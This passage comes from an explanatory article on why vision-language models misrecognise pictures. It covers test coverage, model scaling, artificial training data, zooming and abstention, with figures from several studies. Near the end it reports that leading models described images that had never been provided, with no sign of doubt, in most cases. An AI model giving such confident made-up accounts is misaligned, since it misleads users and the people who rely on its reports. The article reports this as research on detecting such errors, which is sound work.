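The test would still estimate the average error rate well, since it would include about 500 unusual pictures of various kinds. But that estimate holds only if future photographs come from the same source as those in the test, and cameras, packaging and fashions change. A larger test would include more kinds of unusual pictures, but its estimate would depend on the same condition. IFA gave a similar reason for refusing to treat the saw cameras as a full protective device.

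This explains why nobody can guarantee that a system makes no errors, but not why errors are as common as they are. Nobody can guarantee that for a system that fails once in a million pictures either, or for a person. Developers can also limit the kinds of picture a system has to handle. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt takes far fewer kinds of picture than a phone does, so a test can cover much more of what the system will encounter in use.

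### Larger models and artificial examples

Larger models do better, but size seems to improve their reasoning more than their visual perception. The next table shows scores on Yuan and colleagues' cleaned benchmark for the smallest and largest models they tested in each of three open families.

| Family | Weights | Visual perception | Science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 to 27 billion | 55.6% to 58.0% | 31.1% to 46.6% |
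| Gemma 4 | about 2 to 31 billion | 37.7% to 55.8% | 15.3% to 40.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 to 38 billion | 44.1% to 48.7% | 26.3% to 32.5% |

The language model probably accounts for most of the extra weights, which would explain the pattern. The table may understate the gains on easier pictures, because the researchers removed questions that nearly every model got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4 per cent on perception, well above any of these models, so progress hasn't stopped. Udandarao and colleagues also found that larger CLIP models were catching up on rare things. Among the CLIP models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on Let It Wag!

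Longer reasoning is less certain to help. *DatBench* reports that it can lower small models' accuracy on perceptual tasks, but in *CounterCount* it slightly improved counting.

Artificial examples can help when developers know what is missing. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, fine-tuning on artificial pictures of misleading cues more than doubled accuracy. The test covered the kinds of cue the researchers had already collected, so it doesn't show that the model would resist others. Models trained on artificial pictures also still need examples of each object, since Udandarao and colleagues found the same frequency trend in models trained only on such pictures.

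### Higher resolution and zooming

Many vision-language systems shrink a large photograph before encoding it, but can then crop part of the original for a second look. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit for three open models. One of its tests, V*, has 191 questions about small details in large photographs. When the first look had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, the models answered 48 to 59 per cent correctly. At full resolution, the two Qwen models reached 79 to 84 per cent. With a crop of the right region added, all three models scored 91 to 95 per cent at every resolution.

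The crop helped even at full resolution, when it contained no new detail. Ge and colleagues therefore took the errors that zooming had fixed and retested them with a crop made only from the shrunken picture the model had already received. Enlarging this crop fixed 47 to 73 per cent of these errors on their three tests, even with 17 times fewer pixels, while enlarging a random region fixed only 1 to 3 per cent. An object that first covered three by three patches might cover some 256 after enlargement, so the encoder produces many more feature vectors for it. Between 23 and 50 per cent of the fixed errors needed new pixels at that resolution, and this share fell when the first picture was sharper.

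The researchers chose the right region for the model, but in use the model would have to find it. Zooming also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. It cannot restore detail that a camera never recorded, such as the shape of a distant gun 10 pixels long, or teach a model the name of a bird. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) describes a way to avoid zooming when the model is used. Developers generate questions and answers from small crops, then train the model to answer the questions from the whole picture. This narrowed the gap between answers with and without zooming.

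### Declining to answer

A system that could detect its own doubtful answers could pass them to a person, but detecting them is difficult for the same reasons as recognition. *ViLU* (2025) trains an extra network to predict when a CLIP-type model is wrong, and tests it on 12 image collections. The usual measure is the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of the right ones. This share averaged 70.5 per cent for an existing method and 68.6 per cent for the new network. Training the network on pictures of the test categories lowered the average to 63.1 per cent, but the share was still about 80 per cent on aircraft types. Passing doubtful answers to a person therefore also works better for things well represented in training, and it misses most errors unless the threshold also rejects many correct answers.

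High scores on tests of abstention can also be misleading. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that simple probes could often identify the unanswerable questions from their wording alone, and did so perfectly in one test, because of how the designers had written the questions.

Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that had not been provided. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate for most models to between 90 and 100 per cent. In a separate study of heart images, the researchers reduced it to zero, without losing diagnostic accuracy, by adding a program that compared the models' answers with those they gave to reworded questions and to questions without the image. Such a check can catch an answer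 that doesn't depend on the image, but it may miss a model mistaking a finger for a hot dog, because that answer may depend on the image.
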